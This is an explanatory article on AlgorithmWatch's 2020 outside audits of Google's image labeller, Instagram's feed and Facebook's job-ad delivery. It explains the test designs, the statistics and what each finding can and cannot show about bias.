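# AlgorithmWatch's bias tests by Nicolas Kayser-Bril: image labels, Instagram and job ads

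## Who ran the tests, and how a system can be tested from outside

In 2020 the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril and his colleagues at AlgorithmWatch tested several commercial systems built by Google and Facebook. They found that Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer as a gun when a dark-skinned hand held it. Photos showing skin made up a larger share of Instagram feeds than of the posts from the accounts in those feeds, and Facebook showed the same kind of job ad to very different shares of men and women. The testers had no access to the systems' code or data, so they used outside tests, also known as black-box audits. In these, a tester varies what goes into a system, records what comes out, and draws conclusions from the results.

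AlgorithmWatch is a non-governmental, non-profit organisation with offices in Berlin and Zurich. It investigates automated systems that make or shape decisions about people, and employs reporters, technical researchers and policy campaigners.

Kayser-Bril, a French-German data journalist and self-taught programmer, is AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism. Before that, he built the data journalism team at the French site OWNI and co-founded Journalism++, which he managed from 2011 to 2017, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Dr. Nicolas Kayser-Bril*. He both ran and reported on the 2020 tests, sharing the technical work with other data journalists.

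### Why test from outside

A reporter who wants to know how Instagram ranks photos would ideally read its code, the data its models learned from, and the logs of what it showed to whom. Facebook, which owns Instagram, keeps all of these closed. Instagram offered researchers no programming interface and did not respond to requests for information, according to SIDN's *Help AlgorithmWatch map Instagram's political impact*. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) explain in *Auditing Algorithms* that platforms generally guard their algorithms as trade secrets because they regard them as valuable property. A less self-serving reason for secrecy is that published ranking rules help spammers, which is why the discussion site Reddit kept part of its voting system secret although its code was otherwise open.

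The code alone would probably not have settled much. As Sandvig and colleagues point out, nobody writes a line that checks whether a person is white and then discriminates. The behaviour comes from the code and the data it processes. Expert programmers who read Reddit's published ranking code disagreed in public about what it did, and some resorted to feeding data into it and looking at the results, as an outsider would have done from the start.

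Social scientists had worked this way for decades. According to Head and Metaxa's *AI Auditing*, activists in the 1940s visited housing providers to see whether they treated people of colour equally, and in the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development made the audit a formal research method. Later researchers sent letters instead of visitors. In the best-known example, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads with fictitious CVs that were identical except for the name. White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made the same comparison in online advertising and found that ads on Google were 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for Black-sounding names.

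For online platforms, Sandvig and colleagues distinguished five designs:

- In a code audit, researchers obtain the algorithm and read it.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they collect what ordinary users see in normal use, by survey or with software.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated requests.
- In a sock puppet audit, programs pose as users.
- In a crowdsourced audit, hired or volunteer humans do the posing.

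They thought the last design the most promising, partly because US computer-crime law threatened researchers who used scripts and fake accounts but seemed unlikely to apply to paid human testers. Kayser-Bril's tests do not fit neatly into this scheme. Sending pictures to Google's labelling service resembles a scraping audit but adds a controlled comparison. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later listed audits through a programming interface as a separate type. The Instagram project was mostly a noninvasive user audit. Buying ads as an ordinary customer is hard to place in any of the five categories.

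For judging the results, the category of test matters less than the kind of claim its design can support. A test might establish that an error exists, how often it occurs, or why. Evidence that an error exists is often easy to get, but establishing its frequency or cause takes much more work.

### The paired test, and how a labeller reaches its labels

A paired test compares two inputs that should differ in only one feature. To test an image labeller for skin tone, the tester copies a photo, lays a translucent colour over the skin in the copy, sends both versions to the service and compares the labels it returns. Kayser-Bril recalls in *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* that in April 2020 Google's service returned "gun" for a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand and "tool" for the same photo with a light overlay on the hand.

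Developers train the labeller on a very large number of pictures that people have annotated by hand. The program adjusts its internal values until patterns in the pixels predict the annotators' words. For a new picture, it then computes a confidence score for each label, which in Google Cloud's documentation runs from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (very high confidence). A sample response there has "Street" at 0.87, "Night" at 0.80 and "Alley" at 0.71. The scores do not have to add up to 1, since one picture can show a street and an alley at night. The customer does not receive labels that score below a confidence threshold.

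Suppose that threshold is 0.60, and "gun" scores 0.61 for one picture in a paired test and 0.59 for the other. The customer gets "gun" only for the first picture, although the model scored the two almost the same. So the scores, where a tester has them, are more informative than whether a word appears. A company can also make an embarrassing label disappear by raising the threshold, without changing what the model has learned.

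Skin tone can enter the calculation even if nobody intends it to. The program keeps whatever patterns help it match the annotators' words, including accidental ones. In *Undress or fail*, Kayser-Bril gives the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from dogs using pictures found online, and that labels any such animal "wolf" if it stands on snow. Skin colour is in the pixels too, so if the training pictures showed dark hands with weapons more often than with household devices, dark skin would raise the score for "gun". BriefCam, a company that sells video analysis to police forces, told AlgorithmWatch that its software could not discriminate because it did not use skin tone as a variable. Kayser-Bril calls this a common misconception in *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination*. He is right about the mechanics, because leaving out a skin tone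 variable does not remove skin tone from a photograph.

This explains how such an error could arise, but not what caused a particular one. Too few Black people in the training pictures, prejudiced annotators, or engineers who never optimised for fairness could each produce the same wrong label. Kayser-Bril accepts that nobody can tell which cause was responsible without an independent audit of the system.

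A single failing pair proves that the error exists and refutes any claim that the service ignores the feature that changed, but it doesn't show how often the error occurs. A tester might have tried fifty pairs and published only the one that failed. To estimate the rate, the tester would need to try many pairs, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, and report all the results, including the pairs that passed.

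An overlay changes colour and contrast, which is not quite the same as changing the person's race. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes the same dispute over the CV studies, where a name may suggest social class as well as race, or may be less familiar. The overlay still gives a much closer comparison than two photographs of different people, which also differ in angle, background and light.

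### Buying ads: targeting and delivery

Two selections decide who sees an ad on Facebook. The advertiser makes the first, called targeting, by choosing who may see the ad. In 2016 reporters at the US newsroom ProPublica tested the limits of targeting by buying an ad in Facebook's housing categories. They aimed it at people looking for a home and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic people. Facebook approved the ad within 15 minutes, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Lets Advertisers Exclude Users by Race*, although US law bans housing ads that express a racial preference. The company answered that its policies forbade discriminatory use and that an "ethnic affinity" was not a race, since it inferred the category from the pages and posts a user had liked. After several more years of criticism, it removed categories such as "African-American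 multicultural affinity" in 2020, according to The Markup's *Facebook Got Rid of Racial Ad Categories. Or Did It?* (2021).

ProPublica tested what advertisers could do. It did not test what Facebook does with an ad whose buyer excludes nobody. Even then, the platform chooses who within the targeted audience sees the ad, a step called ad delivery.

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook delivers ads through an auction. The advertiser submits text and a picture, picks an audience, and sets a budget and a goal such as clicks. Each time a user's screen has room for an ad, Facebook holds an auction among the ads whose audience includes that user, usually placing the bids on the advertisers' behalf. According to Facebook's documentation at the time, the ad with the highest "total value" won, even if another ad had a higher bid. Total value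 combined the bid with the estimated rate at which people act on the ad and with the ad's quality and relevance to the user.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can separate men from women. An advertiser bids €1 per click on an ad for truck drivers. The platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click, so showing the ad is worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If a rival ad is worth 1.5 cents for everybody, the truck ad wins only the auctions for men, and no women see it. Real auctions have many rivals with different bids, so the split would normally be less extreme, but the auction can still enlarge a modest difference in the predictions.

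Prices can also skew an ad's audience. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will lose more of the auctions for women, regardless of its content. Ali and colleagues ran identical ads on different daily budgets and found that the audience went from over 55% men at very low budgets to under 45% men at high ones.

Kayser-Bril's second design tests how platforms deliver ads. He and the data journalist Moritz Zajonz bought ads for six occupations in five European countries, each linking to real vacancies, and chose no targeting except the location, which the platforms require. They varied the occupation and the accompanying text and picture. They kept the targeting the same, and also the running time, because different people are online at different hours. They used the platforms' reports to advertisers to count impressions (single showings of an ad) by gender.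 AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* explains that the team expected roughly the same gender split across ads, not an even split for each one. The evidence therefore comes from comparing ads. A single ad that reached 60% men would mean little, since more men than women might have been online.

On Facebook, ads for truck drivers and for child care workers reached largely separate audiences. When ads with equal targeting run at the same time and reach different shares of men and women, the difference must come from something in delivery, not from the advertiser's targeting. The design also measures the size of the skew for these ads, though six occupations are too few to generalize to all job ads on Facebook.

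A test that finds a difference in delivery does not by itself show the cause. Users might have clicked differently in the first hours, the platform might have sorted the ads before anyone clicked, or rival advertisers might have raised the price of reaching one group. Narrowing down the cause takes further experiments. Kayser-Bril and Zajonz checked the figures several times while the ads ran to see whether the gap was there from the start, as Kayser-Bril explains in *There are still many questions that are not answered* (Fillis). In a follow-up, they changed the wording or picture of a single ad. Ali and colleagues made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while the image data remained in the file. The ads still reached different audiences depending on the hidden picture, which is good evidence that software classifies the image and steers the ad accordingly.

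### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and an ad can involve either. Under the 2006 directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of their sex than another person in a comparable situation. For example, an employer who restricts a job ad to men discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination, which requires no intent, occurs when a seemingly neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary.

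A rule like "show each ad to the people most likely to click" looks neutral in this sense, but several legal experts told AlgorithmWatch that Facebook's automated delivery amounted to indirect discrimination. An outside test can provide evidence of the disadvantage, but it provides much less evidence about whether the disadvantage is justified. That dispute would be about the platform's aim and whether a less lopsided way of delivering job ads could achieve it.

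### Data donation

Instagram's feed is personalised, so an outsider cannot query it in general. Kayser-Bril's third design therefore relies on data donation, in which volunteers let researchers record what a platform shows them, here through a Firefox or Chrome add-on. AlgorithmWatch's *Help us unveil the secrets of Instagram’s algorithm* describes the procedure. Each volunteer followed three accounts that the team had chosen from a pool of people who earn money through Instagram. The add-on opened the volunteer's feed at regular intervals and noted which posts from the chosen accounts appeared near the top, usually among the first dozen. It replaced usernames with codes that the team could not reverse. Separately, the team collected everything those accounts published and ran the photos through Google's image-labelling service to sort them by how much skin they showed.

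Schacht (2020), in *Undress or fail*, the statistical write-up, gives the measure:

share of such photos among posts encountered ÷ share among posts published

If 20% of published posts show swimwear and 30% of the posts in volunteers' feeds do, the ratio of the second share to the first is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that swimwear was as common in the feeds as in the published posts. The calculation assumes that every post by the accounts a volunteer followed could have appeared in that volunteer's feed, but whether it could depended on when the account posted and when the add-on checked the feed.

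The researchers varied nothing apart from asking volunteers to follow certain accounts. They took the posts as the creators made them and did not hold constant a post's popularity or the tastes of the person scrolling. The ratio can therefore show how strongly a kind of photo was over-represented in these volunteers' feeds, but it cannot show that Instagram's ranking responds to bare skin itself, because swimwear photos might also attract more likes, and the ranking might respond to those. Sandvig and colleagues had warned of this weakness in user audits, and of the difficulty of recruiting a sample varied enough to represent users at large. They expected browser plug-ins to solve a third problem, people's unreliable memory of what they saw online. With a few dozen volunteers, some of whom contributed far more data than others, one person's habits could shift the overall result, so Schacht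 also calculated the ratio separately for each volunteer who had donated more than 30 times.

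## Tests of image labels and the Instagram feed, from 2020

### The thermometer and the gun

The thermometer finding comes from two comparisons that later accounts tend to merge. The first used photographs of two people, each holding a thermometer. Google's labelling service returned "gun" for the photo of a dark-skinned person and "electronic device" for a similar photo of a light-skinned person, as Kayser-Bril reported in *AlgorithmWatch identifies racial bias in Google Vision Cloud algorithm; Google apologises* (2020). The second, on 3 April 2020, was the paired test with the light overlay on a single photograph, where the contrasting labels were "gun" and "tool". Kayser-Bril himself mixed up the two comparisons a few weeks later, when he wrote of a "tool" in a hand "that had a light skin tone", which sounds like a second person's hand.

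In response, Tracy Frey, Google's director of product strategy and operations, called the result unacceptable, acknowledged its connection with racism and apologised for any harm. Google's investigation found that the service mislabelled some objects as firearms "across a range of skin tones", and found "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". The company adjusted the confidence scores to make firearm labels more accurate. Kayser-Bril later said that the service now shows "gun" only when its confidence is very high.

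Google's finding that the errors occurred across a range of skin tones does little to support its last finding. Suppose the service detected a firearm in 1% of harmless photos with light-skinned hands and in 3% of those with dark-skinned hands. The errors would still occur across a range of skin tones, but three times as often for dark-skinned people. Frey's statement, as Kayser-Bril quoted it, included no error rates. The stricter standard for "gun" should reduce false alarms for everybody, but also cause the service to miss some real guns.

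AlgorithmWatch had no rates either, though its summary of the story called the wider problem "likely much broader". Settling the question would have required many pairs of images, and a sign test is a simple way to evaluate them. The tester looks only at pairs whose two versions get different labels. If skin tone made no difference, each label would be equally likely to go to either version.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten pairs differ and the dark hand gets "gun" in nine of them. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, of which 11 give nine or ten heads. Another 11 give nine or ten tails, so the p-value is 22 out of 1,024, or about 0.02. With only one differing pair, p is always 1, so the test gives no evidence of a pattern. Even if five pairs differed and all went the same way, p would be about 0.06. The ten pairs would also have to be independent, since ten crops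 of one photo are closer to a single observation. The test also measures only the direction of the errors, not how common they are. Nine of ten differing pairs going against dark skin would give the same p-value whether the service had been tested on 20 pairs or 20,000, but the fault would be disastrous for the service in the first case and rare in the second.

The overlay raises a different problem, because it can shift the hue of the skin and flatten its texture as well as lighten it. In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) measured the hue of skin, from red to yellow, alongside its tone, from light to dark, and found biases in image datasets and models that the light-to-dark scale alone had not revealed. One useful control would be an equally opaque overlay in the hand's original shade. If that also made the "gun" label disappear, the lighter skin could not be the explanation.

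Researchers had already run a more systematic search in *FairTest* (2015), which introduced a tool for finding unwanted associations in software and tested it on a ready-made image tagger. The tagger assigned five labels to each of 1,405 photos of Black people and 1,243 photos of white people, and the tool listed the labels most strongly associated with each group. "Cattle" was among the labels that went disproportionately to Black people, although none of the tagged photos showed a farm animal. Black people also got the label "person" less often. This design is much better than a single pair at detecting a pattern, but worse at isolating skin tone, because the two sets of photos can differ in clothing, setting and much else.

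### Police video

Google's customers could build the labels into their own products, and how much a wrong label matters depends on the product. On 28 April 2020 Kayser-Bril published a follow-up on police use of automated surveillance. At least 11 local forces in Europe, including those in Warsaw, Mannheim, Toulouse and Kortrijk, were using software that was supposed to spot theft, assault or a car in a bus lane in surveillance footage. He asked the vendors what data they had trained the software on and how they made sure it did not discriminate.

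BriefCam, whose software police used in places including Warsaw and Roubaix, denied that software without a skin tone variable could discriminate. It also said that its training data covered several genders, ages and races "without minority bias", but declined to provide details or evidence. Kayser-Bril disputed the point about variables by citing Google Translate, which used a masculine German noun for "they are doctors" and a feminine one for "they are nurses", although nobody had programmed it to do so.

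The research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, which supplied Mannheim's system, had a better argument. Its spokesperson said that skin tone plays no part because the software builds a three-dimensional model of the body and analyses movements, not images. If that description is right, skin colour would not affect the final decision. But the software first has to find the body in the camera picture, and it might do this less reliably for some people than for others. The institute gave no details of its training data either.

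Kayser-Bril tested none of these police systems, so the article has no evidence that any force's software treated people unequally. It does show a risk and a lack of checks. None of the vendors or cities he contacted had audited whether the results were the same for all citizens. Nicole Romain, a spokesperson for the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, said that any institution using such technology should assess its effects on fundamental rights, but knew of no such assessment in policing.

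False weapon alerts can reach the police. In October 2025, officers handcuffed and searched a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore after a detection system flagged a bag of chips as a firearm. The OECD's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Snack Bag for Weapon* (2025) records the case but includes no test of whether skin tone played a role.

### "Animal" and "Mammal"

AlgorithmWatch's next labelling test began when a reader, Roy A., noticed that his iPhone 8 filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". Roy A. is a Berlin lawyer who campaigns against discrimination. Kayser-Bril's article on the case lists its last edit as 14 May, without a year. It most likely dates from 2021, because it says the thermometer story happened "in 2020".

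Apple's labels were erratic. A white colleague at AlgorithmWatch said that her children had also ended up under "Animal". But when the testers compared the picture that Roy A. had reported with a slightly modified version, the phone put both under "People" and only the original, which had darker-skinned characters, under "Animal" as well. Google's service likewise applied "Mammal" only to the darker characters. The team then tried other cartoon characters, and in most cases a dark overlay was enough for Google's service to label the character an animal instead of a human. This test improves on the thermometer test because it used several pictures and added dark skin instead of removing it. However, Kayser-Bril does not give the number of characters, so nobody can run the sign test on them, and drawings may not be a good guide to photographs.

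He also argued from a quick search on Google Images that Google applies "Mammal" only to animals. A study from the same year makes that doubtful. For *Shifting Our Awareness, Taking Back Tags*, Barlas, Krahn and colleagues sent 597 standardised portraits to Google and four other services in August 2021, repeating an audit from October 2018. Google's labels for the portraits now included "mammal", "vertebrate" and "human body", none of which had appeared for them in 2018. So the label does not by itself mean that Google had mistaken a person for an animal. It is still odd that "Mammal" appeared for the darker version of a picture and not for the lighter one. Judging this would require a breakdown of the label by race, which Barlas and colleagues do not give.

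Frey again called the result unacceptable and said that several teams were investigating. This time she added that even an accurate model may learn or amplify existing biases, including racial ones. The remark is general but goes further than Google's answer of April 2020. Apple did not reply.

Kayser-Bril suspected that Google was still fixing individual errors without addressing their cause, as it had done before. In 2015 Google Photos labelled two Black people "gorillas", and the company ended up blocking the label, even for pictures of gorillas. Eight years later neither Google's nor Apple's photo app could find a gorilla, according to The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). Blocking one label doesn't prevent errors with others, and in 2025 a photographer who searched Apple Photos for "dog" got a portrait of a woman whose dark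 skin the photographer had deliberately emphasised, as PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) recounts. This is a single picture with no lighter copy for comparison, so it is weaker evidence than even the thermometer pair.

### What larger re-tests found

Barlas and colleagues used portraits of people who all had neutral expressions and wore grey T-shirts. They also knew each person's self-reported race and gender, so they could compare groups and estimate rates. At Amazon, the odds that a Black person received correct gender tags were about 19% lower than for an Asian person, the reference group. At Clarifai they were about 12% lower, much as in 2018. The other two services that still used gender tags, Imagga and Microsoft, showed no significant difference by race, though both were poor at recognising women of any race.

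Google was no longer part of that comparison because it had announced in early 2020 that it would remove gender labels. The re-test confirmed the removal. It also showed that Google's service no longer used "person" for any of the 597 portraits, although the company had said that "person" would replace the gendered words. *Person, Human, Neither*, by Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, had earlier audited six taggers to see whether they recognise people as people.

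None of this work repeats the thermometer test, because standardised portraits do not show people holding objects. Barlas and colleagues also note that repeating an audit cannot explain why a service changed.

Skin tone still affects the results of newer software that answers questions about a picture in words. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested several such models by asking, for example, whether the person in the image was affectionate, and recording the probability of a "yes". In every model, that probability differed across ten skin-tone groups by more than chance would explain, but this doesn't show how large the differences were.

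### The Instagram feed

The Instagram investigation, published in June 2020, began with a complaint from people who find clients on the platform. A food entrepreneur with 53,000 followers told Kayser-Bril that her pictures reached few of them unless she posed in swimwear. Her followers might have preferred the swimwear pictures, or Instagram might have been showing them her other pictures less often.

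AlgorithmWatch and the European Data Journalism Network asked 26 volunteers to install the browser add-on and follow some of 37 creators. The creators, 14 of them men, came from 12 countries and worked mostly in food, travel, fitness, fashion or beauty. Between February and May they published 1,737 posts with photos. Of these, 362 (21%) showed a bare-chested man or a woman in a bikini or underwear. Such posts made up 30% of the creators' posts that appeared in the volunteers' feeds. Kayser-Bril reported that posts with undressed women were 54% more likely to appear and posts with bare-chested men 28% more likely, while pictures of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely.

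The statistical write-up by Schacht, dated 22 May, has somewhat different figures:

| | Kayser-Bril's article | Schacht's write-up |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 26 | 31, of whom 26 sent data |
| Creators | 37 | 46, of whom volunteers followed 41 |
| Posts | 1,737 | 1,831 |
| Photos | 2,400 | 2,886 |
| Excess for women's pictures | 54% | 56% |
| Excess for men's pictures | 28% | 35% |

Neither text explains the gap. The article covers four fewer creators and about a hundred fewer posts, so it probably uses a slightly different selection from the same data. The gap hardly affects the main result. Schacht's counts for women and men add up to about 20% of published posts and 30% of posts seen, assuming that few posts fell into both groups.

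"More likely to appear" is a loose description of what the team measured. Schacht counted every sighting, so a post that turned up in ten checks of a feed counted ten times. According to the write-up, the team considered counting each post once but rejected this because repetition is itself a form of preference. That is defensible, but it means the 54% doesn't measure how much more likely a follower was to see a given post at all.

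### How solid the statistics are

Schacht tested the difference with a z-test for two proportions, which divides the gap between two shares by the gap that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Pictures of women made up 20.8% of posts seen (p₁, 609 of 2,924) and 13.3% of posts published (p₂, 244 of 1,831). The pooled share p is 17.9%. This gives a z of about 6.6, far above the 1.64 needed for significance in a one-sided test at the 5% level. For pictures of men, z is about 3.0.

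The formula wrongly assumes that all 2,924 sightings are independent. They involved only 549 different posts, an average of about five sightings each. Repeat sightings show the same photo, so they add almost no information about which photos get into feeds. A rough correction is to put 549 into the formula in place of 2,924. For women, z falls to about 4.3, which is still strong. For men, it falls to about 1.9, which just passes the one-sided test but would fail a two-sided one, where the threshold is 1.96. A two-sided test would have been better for men, because the team had started from the hypothesis that showing skin helps women's pictures and not men's.

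This correction is still too generous, because a few volunteers supplied a large share of the data. In an invented example, two creators publish 100 posts each. Swimwear appears in 40% of the first creator's posts and none of the second's, so it appears in 20% of all posts. One volunteer follows the first creator, another follows the second, and Instagram picks at random which posts to show them. If the first volunteer's browser records three times as many sightings as the second's, swimwear makes up 30% of all sightings. The data would then show a 50% excess of swimwear even though Instagram didn't favor it.

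Schacht's ratios for the more active volunteers avoid this problem, because each compares a feed only with the accounts that volunteer followed. Most volunteers showed the overall pattern, but about a third did not, though Kayser-Bril's article describes the exceptions as "a small minority". The sign test from the thermometer example can be applied here, with volunteers in place of pairs. Even if all 26 had donated enough data to be included, and 17 of their feeds had favoured skin, p would be about 0.17. This test is too cautious, because it ignores the size of each difference, and Schacht noted that the large differences were usually towards more skin. Still, the evidence looks much weaker when the unit is the volunteer rather than the sighting. The write-up called for more volunteers and more accounts.

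Google Vision, the service that sorted the photos, had also mistaken a thermometer for a gun. Google changed the service in April, midway through the data collection. For the main figures, Schacht used labels such as "Bikini" and "Lingerie" for women and "Barechested" for men, after checking samples of pictures by hand. A second measure used Google's rating of how "racy" a picture was. Racy posts made up 38.5% of those published and 48.3% of those seen, so their share was about 25% higher among posts seen, a smaller excess than in the main figures.

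Random labelling errors would probably not have produced the result. If the true shares were 20% and 30%, and Google's software wrongly detected swimwear in one in ten of the other posts, the measured shares would be 28% and 37%, and the excess would shrink from 50% to 32%. Errors that depend on who is in the picture are more worrying. Kayser-Bril reported that the service returned the label "beauty" only for women, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a study of photos of members of the US Congress in which Google's labels reproduced gender stereotypes. If the software detected underwear more readily on some creators than on others, and those creators were popular for unrelated reasons, the measured excess would be too high. Kayser-Bril thought it very likely that Facebook's own image software had similar biases, but he could not check.

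### Facebook's reply

Facebook did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions. It sent a statement calling the research "flawed in a number of ways", but did not name any flaws. The company said Instagram ranks posts based on the content and accounts a user has shown an interest in, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear".

Kayser-Bril had already argued that if Instagram followed personal taste, the volunteers' feeds should lean in different directions, but most leaned the same way. However, people can share tastes. If many people linger on swimwear photos, a system that ranks by interest will favour such photos for most of them. Facebook's description and the volunteers' data can therefore both be right, and creators who want to be seen would feel the same pressure to undress even if the feed only reflected users' interests.

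His other argument came from a patent that Facebook engineers published in 2015. It describes software that analyses a picture as soon as a user posts it and estimates how much engagement it will attract. The estimate can draw on the behaviour of all users, not just the person whose feed it is, and on features of the photo such as the "state of undress" of the people in it. This suggests that Facebook engineers had considered a factor similar to swimwear. But companies patent many things they never build, so the patent does not establish how Instagram ranked photos in 2020.

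## The job-ad experiment on Facebook and Google, 2020

Kayser-Bril took the idea of buying job ads from a 2019 study by Ali and colleagues at Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the research organisation Upturn. They had spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. Most of these promoted entertainment or lifestyle topics, where an uneven audience is unlikely to matter legally, but one set advertised eleven kinds of job, including lumberjack, nurse, lawyer and taxi driver. Each job had five versions of the ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no person. The ads linked to real job listings and ran for 24 hours with the same bidding strategy and target audience.

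The audience for the lumber job ads was 90% men, while the audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% women. Eleven jobs make 55 pairs to compare, and with that many comparisons, a difference could easily look significant by chance. The team therefore required a p-value below about 0.0002 for each pair instead of 0.01, and most of the differences were still significant.

Facebook tells advertisers the gender of an ad's audience but not its race, so Ali and colleagues estimated race using North Carolina's public voter records, which list it. They uploaded an audience of white voters from one group of regions and Black voters from another, then used Facebook's report of where it had shown each ad to work out roughly who had seen it. By this estimate, the audience was 72% white for the lumber ads and 75% Black for the taxi driver ads. These figures are less reliable than the ones for gender,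 because interest in a job might differ between regions for local reasons. The team controlled for this in the housing ads by running each ad again with the regions swapped, but it used only one audience for the job ads.

### Six jobs in five countries

AlgorithmWatch published its European version of the experiment on 18 October 2020. Kayser-Bril and Zajonz had advertised for machine learning developers, truck drivers, hairdressers, child care workers, legal counsels and nurses in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. Some of the jobs had a strong gender stereotype and some did not. Kayser-Bril told Fillis that they avoided occupations such as midwife, where the stereotype matches reality, and picked nurses and child care workers because men do those jobs too. Each ad had a picture related to the job and used the masculine form of the job title. It linked to search results on Indeed,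 a job portal with a site in all five countries, because the team thought advertising invented jobs was unethical.

The team had a budget of €1,200 from Journalismfund.eu and did not spend all of it. Each ad ran for only a few hours. Kayser-Bril put the total at around 300,000 impressions and a few thousand clicks, but the article's chart comparing the jobs covers 102,472 impressions. The team also ran follow-up ads and extra experiments for its media partners, which probably account for at least part of the difference.

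In Germany the results on Facebook were:

| Ad | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 4,864 | 386 | 93% |
| Child care worker | 258 | 6,456 | 4% |

These two ads ran at exactly the same time and drew on the same pool of users, so it makes more sense to compare them with each other than with an even split. Their shares of men differ by 89 percentage points, so at least one must have differed from the share of men in the pool by 44 points or more. The masculine form of the job titles can't explain the gap, because both ads used it.

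Chance is not a plausible explanation for the result. The z-test that Schacht used for the Instagram data gives a value of about 97 here. That is too high because one person can see an ad several times, but z would still be about 31 even if everyone had seen the ad ten times. The small number of ads is a bigger problem. AlgorithmWatch used one picture per job, while Ali and colleagues used five, so an unusual picture could have distorted the result for a whole occupation. But according to AlgorithmWatch's summary for its funder, the pattern held in all five countries, with Facebook showing the child care ads almost exclusively to women and the truck ads almost exclusively to men.

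### Pictures and wording

The German ads differed in occupation, title, picture and destination all at once, so they don't reveal which of these Facebook's software responded to. In France, the team kept the destination, a page of truck-driving jobs, and changed one element of the ad at a time. The legal researcher Wiebke Fröhlich (2021), in *Männer fahren LKW, Frauen erziehen Kinder*, gives the results for four of the five versions:

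| Job title | Picture | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine (*chauffeur*) | Truck | 15% |
| Feminine (*chauffeuse*) | Truck | 19% |
| Both genders (*chauffeur·se*) | Truck | 22% |
| Masculine (*chauffeur*) | Cosmetics | 88% |

Changing the title moved the share of women by at most 7 percentage points, while changing the picture moved it by 73. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Facebook relied mostly on the images. In *Facebook’s Gender Bias*, a report on the experiment by the Swiss television broadcaster RTS, Kayser-Bril said that the ad with cosmetics would be shown only to women, and an ad for female drivers with a truck only to men. In fact, 12% of the people shown the cosmetics ad were men, and 19% of those shown the truck ad were women.

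The comparison was also rather unequal, because adding a suffix to a word is a small change, whereas replacing a truck with cosmetics makes the ad look like an ad for something else. The version with a country road would better show what happens when an employer simply picks a less stereotyped picture, but Fröhlich gives no figure for it.

Ali and colleagues had compared the elements more systematically, using an ad for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. When the ads had only a link and a blank image, the audience was 48% men for bodybuilding and 40% for cosmetics. Adding the headline and text made no appreciable difference. When they added the picture, the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. The conclusion about pictures therefore has good support, though more from the American experiment than from the French one.

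This gives employers some influence over who sees their ads. RTS filmed two recruiters who wanted assistants for a wellness centre and advertised only on Facebook, with gender-neutral wording and a neutral image. They received 40 applications, as many from men as from women. The result is encouraging, but they ran no second ad for comparison, and the mix of men and women who applied may differ from the mix who saw the ad.

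### Before the first click

Facebook could have arrived at the skew by trial and error. It would show a new ad to everybody, notice that more men than women clicked, and shift the remaining impressions towards men. If so, the audience should start out mixed and become more skewed as clicks come in.

Facebook must have started with a prediction, because the figures that Kayser-Bril and Zajonz pulled during the run showed a huge difference between men and women from the beginning. Their click numbers make trial and error even less plausible. A few thousand clicks on 300,000 impressions is about one per hundred, so the first few hundred impressions of an ad would yield only a handful of clicks, far too few to learn much about men and women.

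Ali and colleagues had also tested this by letting their bodybuilding and cosmetics ads run for six and a half hours and then swapping the pictures. Within an hour the gender proportions of the ads' audiences had reversed, though men and women clicked at about the same rates as before. Nearly invisible pictures also steered an ad to different audiences. Together, these results are strong evidence that Facebook's software classifies an ad's content and predicts who will respond.

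Piotr Sapiezynski, a co-author of the American study, told AlgorithmWatch that the predictions probably come from how users reacted to similar ads in the past. He called the mechanism "inherently conservative", since it predicts that the past will repeat itself and helps to make that happen by deciding what people see. The data show that Facebook did not wait to see how users reacted to this particular ad. Kayser-Bril overstated this when he said they showed that Facebook was not using actual user behaviour. If Sapiezynski is right, Facebook used a great deal of data on past behaviour, much of it from other people.

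### Why the Google results are hard to read

The same ads produced smaller gaps on Google. The gap between the ad most shown to men and the ad most shown to women did not exceed 20 percentage points in any country, and the direction was inconsistent. In Germany, the truck-driver ad was the one women saw most.

The smaller gaps on Google do not show that it discriminated less, because the team had to buy the ads differently. On Facebook it used uncapped bids, which let the platform decide how much to offer for each chance to show an ad. Google made the team set a maximum price per click by hand. Kayser-Bril thought this difference probably explained the smaller gaps, because discrimination apparently does not occur when advertisers cap their bids.

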